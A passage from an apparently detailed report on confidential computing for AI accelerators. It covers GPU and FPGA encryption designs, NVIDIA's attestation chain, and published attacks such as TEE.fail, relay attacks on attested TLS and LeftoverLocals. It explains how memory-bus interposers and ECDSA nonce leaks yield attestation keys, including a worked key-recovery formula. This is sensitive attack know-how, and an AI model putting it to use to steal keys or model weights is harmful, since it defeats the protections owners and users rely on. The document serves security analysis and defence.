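The ranges cover different AES settings. Bitcoin mining does a lot of computation on very little data, so encryption barely slows it. LeNet was slow because the accelerator kept waiting for the Shield to compute tags on 4,096-byte chunks of weights. Switching to a tag algorithm that can process several parts of a chunk at once cut LeNet's lowest slowdown from 3.20 to 2.31 times. The largest Shield used about 11% of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small blocks that implement its logic.

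The team didn't test ShEF's secure start-up on a cloud FPGA because Amazon didn't allow them to install a custom start-up process. They tested it on a small Ultra96 board instead, where it took 5.1 seconds. Offering ShEF commercially would require the FPGA's manufacturer to install keys in every chip and the cloud provider to accept the new start-up process.

### Controlling access from the host

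HIX changes the host's processor and leaves the GPU as it is. Jang, Tang and colleagues proposed it in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (2019), a year after Graviton. According to Zhao and colleagues, HIX moves the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. It also modifies the PCIe root complex, the part of the processor that connects it to the bus, so that the operating system can't bypass the enclave and control the GPU directly.

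This stops an attacker who has taken over the operating system, but Zhao and colleagues class HIX as insecure against direct physical attacks. The processor can't enforce its rules on the link itself, where someone could attach a probe or an interposer.

*ACAI* (2023) extends Arm's version of confidential VMs to accelerators, and its results show why designers are tempted to rely on access control. Its prototype attached an unmodified GPU and an unmodified FPGA to a confidential VM. Overhead averaged 49 times native execution in the encrypted mode and 0.7 times in the protected mode, which gives the accelerator controlled access to the VM's memory. The exact figures may not carry over to real servers, because the prototype used Arm's public simulator for the processor's new features, but the gap is very large.

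Kunpeng, Huawei's commercial line of server processors, already takes a similar approach. Its documentation explains how to attach an accelerator called the MX C500 directly to a confidential VM. A controller in the PCIe root complex regulates traffic in both directions, so the VM doesn't need to copy data through a bounce buffer. The documentation says that this protects "the entire data link", but the mechanism it describes only filters who may send and receive. The packets would also have to be encrypted to hide their contents from a probe.

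### Putting a controller between the two

A cloud company with thousands of older GPUs can't add AES engines to them, but it could put a controller in front of each GPU to decrypt its incoming traffic.

#### HETEE

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) proposes HETEE, a design whose controller is a small computer with its own processor, memory and disk. The controller is the only unit the customer has to trust. The customer sends encrypted data through the untrusted host to the controller, which decrypts it and runs the job on an accelerator using unmodified standard drivers. The controller also operates the PCIe switches, and can move an accelerator into the protected group for a sensitive job and return it to general use afterwards. The prototype controller ran on a Xilinx ZC706 FPGA board.

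Data travels in plaintext between HETEE's controller and its accelerators, so HETEE puts them all in a tamper-resistant box that a rack of servers can share. Wang and colleagues object that many servers lack the PCIe switching HETEE needs, and that customers have to rewrite their applications to send jobs to the controller.

#### ccAI

Wang and colleagues designed ccAI to avoid both problems. Their controller, built on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA, fits between an ordinary PCIe slot and a single accelerator. The application and the driver run unchanged in a confidential VM on the host. An extra kernel module in the VM encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer. The controller decrypts the data as it moves from the buffer to the accelerator, and encrypts the results on their way back.

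The controller reads the header of each packet and treats it according to its sender, type and address:

| Packet | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Anything from unauthorised software or devices | Blocked |
| Weights, user data and results | Encrypted on the bus, with a check for changes |
| Generic model code and control settings | Readable on the bus, with a check for changes |
| Interrupts and routine status reads | Passed on without a check |

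Leaving some code and settings readable saves work, but it may reveal part of the model's design. In the Hermes attack, Zhu and colleagues identified a model's layers from its compiled kernels and launch commands before looking at any weights. How much an eavesdropper could learn from ccAI depends on which code the operator's rules mark as sensitive.

The short PCIe link between the controller and the accelerator is a more serious weakness because everything on it is in plaintext. Wang and colleagues seal both devices in a chassis with sensors for pressure, temperature and similar signs of tampering, and a customer can check the readings remotely. The chassis protects the weights only if the sensors detect every break-in.

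The prototype worked with three NVIDIA GPUs, an Enflame S60 GPU and a Tenstorrent N150d, which is a dedicated AI chip. On an A100 running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it added less than 1% to the time for a full answer when the model handled one request at a time, and just over 5% with 24 or more requests at once. Performance fell by less than 2% when the team limited the GPU's memory so that the KV cache had to move back and forth between the GPU and the host.

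In the first version, the software in the VM read the address and size of each transfer from the controller separately, which required a slow trip across the bus each time. Model responses took about nine times as long as in the final version, which collects these details in batches, uses the processor's AES instructions and spreads the encryption over several cores. Wang and colleagues compare their overhead with the more than 20% that other studies found on the H100, but those studies used different hardware and tests.

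### What current chips offer

Cloud companies had not widely deployed any of these research designs by late 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* found in May 2026 that support for confidential computing still varied between commercial accelerators, and that the manufacturers' threat models excluded physical attacks.

**Google's TPUs** need protection even if the host runs a confidential VM. Zhao and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a TEE in the host's processor doesn't directly extend to accelerators such as TPUs. The TPU has to receive the model in a form it can use, so either the chip or something in front of it would have to decrypt the traffic.

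**Amazon's Trainium** servers use Nitro, virtualisation hardware that Amazon designed to keep its staff out of customers' machines. Nitro makes it harder for an employee to copy the weights with software, but it wouldn't stop a technician with a PCIe analyzer unless the traffic were also encrypted. The customer has to trust Amazon for both the access restrictions and any encryption, since Amazon makes the accelerator, designs the server and runs the data centre.

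**AMD** makes both processors and accelerators, but its support for TDISP in server processors covers only the host's end of the link. In their comparison of widely used GPUs, Wang and Oswald list confidential computing as a feature of only the H100. The AMD cards they compare are consumer Radeon models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Instinct accelerators that AMD sells for AI support it.

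**Huawei** has the Kunpeng controller on the host side and a research design, Ascend-CC, on the accelerator side. Neither is evidence that the Ascend chips now on sale encrypt their PCIe traffic.

**Small edge modules** plug into a camera, robot or single-board computer through USB or a narrow PCIe connection. USB has no standard encryption for data on the cable, and PCIe encryption is optional, so the module's maker would have to add its own. Some products store the model as an encrypted file, but this protects the weights on the cable only if the file stays encrypted until it reaches the module's chip, as it does on Graphcore's IPU.

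These modules are also the easiest to tap. The product's owner has physical access to the module and can take as long as they like. A common 5-gigabit USB connection carries about a hundredth as much data per second as the PCIe 5.0 link of a data-centre GPU, so a much cheaper recorder can keep up.

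## How is an accelerator's identity proved, and how was the proof forged?

Encryption does not protect against a counterfeit accelerator, so a model owner wants proof of what the device is and how it is set up before releasing anything. On NVIDIA's GPUs, this proof turned out to depend heavily on the host's processor. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could pass the check while running GPU work with no protection.

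### How a GPU proves what it is

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the signature checks at boot aren't enough, because genuine firmware may still be an old version with a known flaw. Attestation lets the customer check the firmware version and the confidential mode setting.

The proof starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip. According to NVIDIA, no software or firmware ever sees this key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. (A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.)

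The GPU signs its reports with a different key, which it derives at boot. Permanent code in the GPU System Processor starts first, authenticates the first firmware image and measures certain security fuses. The GPU derives an attestation key pair from these measurements, and the device identity key signs a certificate for it. That makes five certificates between a report and NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
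|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner key | GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's key for the GPU model | Driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root key | Driver |
| Root | Itself | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The verifier is a program that runs inside the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues describe its work as follows:

1. It collects the certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a complete false chain that ends in the attacker's root.
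2. It checks the signatures up to the root, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurements, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and checks the signature on them too.
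5. It compares each measurement with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state.

The driver and the GPU have already agreed on session keys, but a cautious customer sends nothing secret until the last step. Revocation helps only after NVIDIA learns that a key has leaked or a firmware version is unsafe.

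The weak point is that the verifier runs on the operator's server, where altered software in the VM could approve any GPU, even if no GPU is present. The model owner therefore also needs the processor's report on the VM. Intel describes this as a challenge for customers, because the processor and the GPU have independent TEEs and the evidence for each comes from a different service. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service can now check both reports as one bundle.

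Even then, the GPU's report identifies a GPU, while the processor's report identifies the software in a VM. The customer relies on that software to collect the GPU's report from the GPU it is actually using.

### Releasing the key to the model

Once both reports pass, a key service can send the VM the key to the encrypted weights. NVIDIA notes that this normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

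OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, is trying to standardise this step. In September 2026 it released a preview of the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for builders whose weights run on other people's hardware. One of its executives described the aim as "WCM protects the model from the customer". *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works. The software that wants to run the model asks a key broker for a single-use random challenge. The processor's report, and the GPU's where the owner requires one, must be tied to the challenge, a measurement of the running software, and a transport key for that launch. The challenge prevents an attacker from submitting an old report. The broker then encrypts the model's key so that only the software identified in the report can open it.

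OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration proves much less because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but a builder still has to test the hardware.

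Pogorelec also points out that no test lets a broker distinguish a valid signature made by the chip from one made by someone who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers had already extracted such keys from Intel's processors by the time OPAQUE released the standard.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

The attack depends on how processors encrypt memory. AES-GCM, which protects the bus, uses a new IV for every message, so the same data looks different each time. Intel's and AMD's server processors use AES-XTS or a close relative for the memory of confidential VMs, and these have no IV that changes. For a 16-byte block of plaintext *P*, AES-XTS computes

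*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *E* is AES encryption under a secret key and *T*, the "tweak", is a value that depends on the block's physical address. Two blocks with the same contents at different addresses have different ciphertexts. But at one address *T* never changes, so as long as the key stays the same, equal plaintext gives equal ciphertext. Suppose a program writes to the same address three times:

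| Write | Plaintext | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 00 00 00 00 … | 7B E1 40 D6 … |
| Second | FF FF FF FF … | 24 9C B3 0F … |
| Third | 00 00 00 00 … | 7B E1 40 D6 … |

Someone recording the bus can see, without knowing the key, that the third write restored the first value. If they can work out what the program wrote the first time, they also know the third value. With enough known examples, they can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext to plaintext for that address.

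Intel's earlier version of SGX, on PC processors, had a stronger design that changed the tweak with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that the server version raised this limit to 1 TB by moving to deterministic encryption, and that it also dropped the checks against altered and replayed data.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyzer to record the signals.

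The recorder could watch only one memory channel, and the Intel servers used at least 16, so the researchers modified the host's operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) lists a compromised operating-system kernel as an extra requirement and gives the attack's duration as three minutes. That requirement would be a real obstacle for an outside intruder, but not for an operator, who already controls the host's operating system.

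#### From ciphertext to a signing key

All SGX and TDX attestation on Intel's processors depends on a program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave. It runs in an SGX enclave and holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. The program uses the PCK to certify the key that signs the machine's attestation reports.

These signatures use an algorithm called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. The software multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To save time, it prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time and looks up the entry for each group of bits. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts. When the software looked up an entry, they matched its ciphertext to the dictionary and learned the next few bits of *k*.

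The rest is algebra. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

Here *z* is a hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve for the key:

*d* = (*s*·*k* − *z*)·*r*⁻¹ mod *n*

For example, suppose *n* = 23, *z* = 4, *r* = 3 and *s* = 5. An attacker who learns that *k* = 5 computes (25 − 4) / 3 = 7, which is the private key. The calculation is the same for real 256-bit values, and a single signature is enough.

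The machines had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched platform, so a customer who insisted on current firmware would have accepted them. With a PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. They could put the expected hash in the report while running different software on a machine with no TEE.

#### Passing NVIDIA's check

Chuang and colleagues then tried this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software containers in TDX. They used two applications built on it, a Jupyter notebook host and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation while the work ran outside any TEE.

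The researchers took an NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU. The report was genuine, with a valid certificate chain and acceptable measurements, but it described a GPU that wasn't doing the work. An honest verifier in a real confidential VM would have collected the report from the GPU attached to that VM. The forged TDX report made it look as if such a verifier was running.

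The failure was in the host's TEE and in the binding between host and GPU. The GPU's fused key stayed secret and nobody broke the AES-GCM encryption on PCIe, so someone with only a PCIe probe still sees ciphertext. But the owner of the 70 GB model could lose the weights anyway, because the key service would receive two valid reports and send the decryption key to the attacker's program. The attacker could then decrypt the file in ordinary host memory, without the weights ever crossing an encrypted bus. TDISP would not prevent this, because it relies on the confidential VM to examine the device and the attacker isn't running one.

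#### Secrets inside the VM

Better protection for Intel's attestation enclave would not fix the vulnerability. The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes keep a shared master key in SGX. They extracted a node's private key directly from its enclave, without using the attestation key, and this gave them the master key.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential VM. AMD had added Ciphertext Hiding to stop a hypervisor from reading the VM's encrypted memory, but a probe on the memory bus can read it without going through the hypervisor. OpenSSL's code was also "constant-time", meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. That protects against attacks that measure timing, but repeated values at the same memory address still produced matching ciphertexts.

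None of these tests targeted a model's decryption key or its weights. How easily either would leak depends on how the software uses it, because the attacker has to recognise repeated values. A key service that creates signatures in the VM would be closer to what the researchers attacked than a 70 GB weights file that the VM reads once.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two earlier attacks from 2025 had already used interposers against Intel's SGX, on older servers with DDR4 memory:

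| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | What the researchers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | SGX and TDX attestation keys, and signing keys in an AMD confidential VM |

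WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and TEE.fail extends it to newer memory and to TDX. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, differs in that its interposer interferes with the signals, making two addresses lead to the same memory. Software that controls one address can then reach data that is supposed to be protected at the other.

The difference affects which defences work. Against Battering RAM and similar attacks, Intel (2025) recommends a memory mode with cryptographic integrity, which lets the processor detect altered data. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, so an integrity check has nothing to detect. Stopping them would require encrypting the same data differently each time, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in existing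 processors with an update.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. Intel cited its 2021 publication on the limits of AES-XTS against physical attackers and decided not to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice repeats that position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a mitigation for the same reason.

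The replies are consistent with the companies' earlier documents and are reasonable for some customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider may worry mostly about a remote intruder in the hypervisor, who can't physically tamper with the hardware. The provider's guards and cameras keep most other people away from the memory slots.

The replies are much less convincing if the operator is the adversary, because excluding physical attacks then excludes the attacker the model owner is most worried about. In the Hermes attack, for example, the customer has the vendor's device on its own premises. The Weight Custody Manifest is meant for much the same situation.

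NVIDIA's protection has an odd gap. Its threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes a probe on the PCIe bus, but the GPU depends on a host TEE whose makers exclude a probe on the memory bus from theirs. A memory-bus probe now costs less than many graphics cards, and an attacker who can reach the PCIe slot can usually reach the memory slots next to it.

Even customers of a well-guarded data centre have some reason to worry, because an attacker can extract a key from their own server at home and use it to impersonate a confidential VM elsewhere. A key service that accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor would accept the attacker's. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a blind spot, because attestation certifies what code is running but not where.

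Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack takes over the chip's security processor through a flaw in how it decrypts firmware, then exploits weak access control on the fuses to read the secret seed from which the processor derives its attestation key. Declaring physical attacks out of scope doesn't cover this attack, although it applies to a particular generation of processor and not to every server with deterministic encryption.

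### Genuine reports on the wrong connection

An attacker may not need to forge a report if they can present someone else's genuine one. A model owner normally talks to a remote VM over TLS, and has to know that the connection ends inside the VM described in the report. Attested TLS is a family of protocols that combine TLS with attestation. Usually the VM puts something specific to the connection, such as a random number or a public key, into a free field of the report before the processor signs it.

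Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven choices for that field in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on models of protocols. All seven failed when the report was sent during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

The simplest case uses only the client's random number. The model owner connects to the attacker by mistake and sends the number. The attacker passes it to a genuine VM, which returns a valid report that contains it. The attacker forwards the report to the owner, who accepts it and sends the model's key over a connection that ends at the attacker.

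Putting the VM's public key in the report makes this harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. That key might leak through a bug in the VM's software, or someone outside the VM may have a copy because they supplied it at run time. An attacker with the key can let the genuine VM produce the report but complete the TLS connection themselves.

#### Why the handshake is too early

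Sardar and colleagues state the goal as a condition on keys. If the client accepts a report on a connection with key *x*, and the VM produced that report on a connection with key *y*, then *x* must equal *y*. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different keys, so a protocol that enforces the condition exposes the attacker.

TLS creates several keys, including the application key, which encrypts the secrets that the client sends. That key depends on the server's whole part of the handshake, including the message that carries the report. The key therefore doesn't exist yet when the report is made, so the report can't contain a value derived from it. The report can only refer to an earlier key, created before the client has authenticated the server.

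#### How serious is it?

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's private AI processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Cocos AI among the systems vulnerable to the flaw. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as WhatsApp's. The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and in July a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its authors. By September there were 11 published notices, two of which rated the problem critical at 9.1 out of 10.

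Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called confidential computing's core mechanism broken. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is correct. The researchers broke particular ways of joining a report to a connection. The processors' signatures were valid, and the encryption between the VM and its GPU was intact. The damage could still be the same as with TEE.fail, since in both cases the owner may send the model's key to the wrong place.

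### Tying a report to a connection or a machine

To fix the relay attack, Sardar and colleagues favour sending the report after the handshake, when both sides have the application key. The protocol needs this step anyway, because long-lived connections need fresh reports from time to time. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, TLSLatch, which attests that the server's key share for the current connection (its public Diffie-Hellman value) originated inside the VM. The client holds back sensitive traffic until it has checked this.

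*PRA-TLS* (2026) instead checks that two TEEs are on the same machine. TEEs on one machine can derive a secret key that TEEs on other machines can't. One TEE encrypts the verifier's random number with this key, and the TEE that received the request tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

Binding a report to a connection doesn't stop someone with a stolen PCK, who can forge a report for their own connection. The owner needs to know which physical machine signed the report. Intel's certificate ties each PCK to a processor's unique ID, so the thief's reports still carry the ID of the machine the key came from. If the verifier accepts only IDs on a trusted list, it will reject the forged report.

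Several schemes create such a list, and they differ mainly in who vouches for the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, compares them:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Only for SEV-SNP, and intended for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for SGX and TDX |
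| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, with its own certificates | The customer must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | The extra component adds its own weaknesses, and takes 300 to 550 ms per report |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registration needs costly evidence, such as witnesses on site |

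Intel's scheme responds directly to the physical attacks. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Its extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's SGX and TDX. The Arm test ran on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

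Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor mitigates relay attacks on attested TLS, at least where the report includes the server's certificate. The reasoning is that if the VM's private key can leak only through a physical attack, a machine in a guarded building is safe. This sets aside software bugs, but Sardar and colleagues list a bug in the VM's code as one way the key could leak. A cautious owner would therefore check both the connection and the machine.

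These schemes identify the host's processor, not the GPU. They can help against the borrowed GPU report. If the host is a real confidential VM on a guarded machine, the owner can again rely on its verifier to examine the attached GPU. They don't help a vendor who ships a model to an untrusted customer, because an ownership certificate would correctly show that the machine belongs to that customer, who can still open the case and install an interposer.

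## Where do weights and inputs remain in plaintext?

Suppose both attestation reports are genuine and come from the right machine. The model is still in plaintext at each end of the bus, because the host has to handle the weights before it encrypts them, and the GPU can't multiply ciphertext. If the 70 GB example model runs on an H100 attached to a confidential VM, there is plaintext in these places:

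| Place | What it holds in plaintext | What keeps the operator out |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's private memory | Weights after the VM decrypts the file, prompts, answers, and any of the KV cache moved off the GPU | The processor's access checks and memory encryption |
| NVIDIA's drivers and CUDA library, inside the VM | The piece of data they are encrypting or decrypting, and the session keys | The same |
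| The host processor's caches and registers | Whatever the VM is working on | Isolation inside the chip |
| The GPU's protected region | All the weights, the KV cache, intermediate results and compiled kernels | Firewalls |
| The GPU's caches, local memory and registers | The numbers in the current calculation | Firewalls, and the difficulty of opening the chip |
| The GPU's security and copy engines | Session keys | Key slots that the hypervisor can't read |

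### Inside the confidential VM

Memory encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the VM's memory, but software inside the VM reads plaintext. It therefore doesn't protect against an intruder who gets into the VM, for example through a bug in the model-serving software. Gu and colleagues point out that such an intruder also defeats the GPU's protection, because the VM has full control over the GPU's configuration. They cite a dozen studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and note that the fixes depend on timely firmware and microcode updates.

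The session keys are in the VM too. Gu and colleagues could record them because they controlled the VM, as a customer would. An intruder with the same control could take the keys and decrypt that session's traffic in the bounce buffer. The exposure is limited to that session, since the hardware destroys the keys when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

After the model has loaded, the VM no longer needs its own 70 GB plaintext copy of the weights. But Linux doesn't normally erase memory when a program frees it, so parts of the weights can stay there until other software overwrites them. To leave fewer copies, the owner can configure the kernel to erase freed memory.

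### The H100's protected region

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. Gu and colleagues explain in their earlier preprint that the GPU relies entirely on access control to protect this memory, because NVIDIA considers probing inside the package highly impractical in its threat model.

Access control starts by dividing GPU memory into a protected region and an open one. Gu and colleagues give the example of protecting 90%, which is 72 GB on an 80 GB card. The example model would fit in that region with 2 GB left for the KV cache, enough for about 6,000 tokens of conversation. The newer B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, loses much less. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode takes a fixed 700 MB on that card.

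The host can still read the open part, so the GPU has to control traffic in both directions. The firewall stops the host from accessing the protected region. The GPU also restricts its own compute engines, because a malicious kernel could otherwise copy the weights into the open part, where the host could read them. Once an engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a memory fault. Data can leave only through engines that encrypt it.

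Confidential mode also closes technicians' other routes into a GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it disables JTAG, a standard interface for debugging chips, and limits the motherboard's management controller to anonymous information about the card's health.

### What the register firewall hides

The host controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. A host that changed the wrong setting might weaken the protection around the memory, so NVIDIA added a firewall called the BAR0 decoupler. It hides most registers from the host but leaves a few open so the operator can still manage the card.

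NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers that remain open. Gu and colleagues tried to measure the firewall by playing the part of a hostile host. Their program read the H100's whole 16 MB register window, 4 bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
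| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The slides for their conference talk summarise this as the decoupler hiding 99.78% of control registers, a slightly stronger claim than the scan can support. A zero may mean that the firewall is hiding a register, the register contains zero, or no register exists at that address. With confidential mode off, four-fifths of the addresses returned errors, so there was probably nothing to hide at many of them. The number of readable values is a more informative measure, and it still fell by 99.7%, from about 333,000 to 1,042.

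The purpose of most of those 1,042 fields is unknown. Gu and colleagues identified one use of the window, which is to give the driver the location of the latest memory-fault report through some of the GPU's registers. This lets the host see that a fault has occurred, but faults are rare, so it reveals little. Other fields may be just as harmless. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack through any of them, but they asked NVIDIA what the fields do and why they have to stay open.

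The scan also only read from the registers, so it would have missed any that return zero but still accept new values. Testing writes on an undocumented chip is much harder, because the tester doesn't know what each write should do. So the scan is good evidence that the host can see very little, but weaker evidence about what it can change.

### Does Blackwell encrypt its memory?

Published accounts disagree about whether newer GPUs still leave their memory in plaintext. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the Blackwell B100 introduces encryption for both HBM and NVLink. Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted in the B200's memory. Wang and Oswald write that even the older Hopper generation encrypts its memory.

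None of them tested the claim. Chrapek and colleagues measured only an H100, because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, and they give no source for their sentence about the B100's HBM. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and measured its speed. Their list of what the B200 encrypts covers PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, but not GPU memory. Wang and Oswald make their remark in passing in a broad survey, and it conflicts with the more detailed study of the H100 by Gu and colleagues.

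NVIDIA's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, presents NVLink encryption and support for TDISP and IDE as Blackwell features, and still excludes sophisticated physical attacks. It mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that GPU memory is encrypted. But the white paper also covers Hopper, and the H100's HBM is in plaintext, so the phrase can't be taken literally for every GPU the paper covers. It may refer to data entering and leaving GPU memory.

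In its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external video memory. The entry for the B200 has no such statement. Both cards belong to the same generation, but the RTX PRO 6000 has GDDR7 chips mounted on the circuit board, while the B200 has HBM inside the package.

This difference probably explains the contradiction, at least in part. Some Blackwell GPUs do encrypt their memory, and the one that NVIDIA documents is the one whose memory wires are exposed:

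| Memory | Where its wires run | Encryption in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| HBM on the H100 | Inside the package | None |
| HBM on the B200 | Inside the package | None documented |
| GDDR7 on the RTX PRO 6000 | Along the circuit board | Yes |
| DDR5 in the host | Along the board and through sockets | Yes, for the VM's private memory |
| DDR4 on an FPGA card | Along the circuit board | Only if the designer adds it |

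GDDR is harder to tap than the host's memory because the chips are soldered on, so an attacker can't pull out a module and insert an interposer. They would have to attach probes to very fast signals without disturbing them. That takes skill, but it doesn't require opening a chip package, so leaving GDDR in plaintext would be much harder to justify. NVIDIA's notes don't specify the cipher or whether the card can detect altered data. If the card always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, as current server processors do, a probe on the board could still reveal when a value repeats.

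Performance tests don't show whether data in HBM is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably, as it does CPUs. NVIDIA later tested a B300 and attributed the overhead instead to submitting work and moving data from the host. Asad and Grunseid likewise found that confidential mode barely affected computation on the B200. Plaintext HBM would explain these results, but so would sufficiently fast encryption hardware.

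NVIDIA's wording for the next generation, Rubin, is broader but no more precise. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". Access control alone could protect memory, so this doesn't imply encryption. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the data as encrypted while it travels between the GPUs and the host processors. Other descriptions of the rack refer to "every bus", but it is unclear whether this includes the connections inside the package between a Rubin GPU and its HBM4 memory. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a model owner should assume that weights are in plaintext in the HBM of all three generations.

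### Wiping memory between customers

The operator can reassign a GPU from one VM to another, which could expose any plaintext left in its memory to the next customer. Gu and colleagues note that GPU memory may contain old session keys as well as data. The GPU therefore has to erase its memory before anyone else can use it.

The memory has to be wiped while the firewall is still up. In the design that Gu and colleagues reconstruct from NVIDIA's patents, the SEC2 engine can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the bus. Turning off confidential mode also requires a reset that wipes the memory, so the operator can't use that switch to read data the last customer left behind.

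The GPU also wipes memory during a session. When the driver frees some pages, it sends signed commands to SEC2, which overwrites the pages. The commands are not encrypted, so the host can see when the VM is freeing memory.

SEC2 reports its progress through unprotected counters, so a hostile host might forge the signal that a wipe has finished and cause the driver to treat pages that still contain data as erased. Those pages would remain inside the protected region, so the host couldn't read them, but another program in the same VM might. Gu and colleagues report that the host can tamper with the signal but don't describe anyone recovering data this way. They couldn't observe the reset between customers because it happens inside closed hardware, so the evidence that it erases everything comes mainly from NVIDIA.

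#### LeftoverLocals

Wiping only a GPU's main memory can leave plaintext elsewhere on the chip. Each group of cores has a small, fast working area called local memory, where a program may leave data after it finishes. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed that another program could read this data on GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination.

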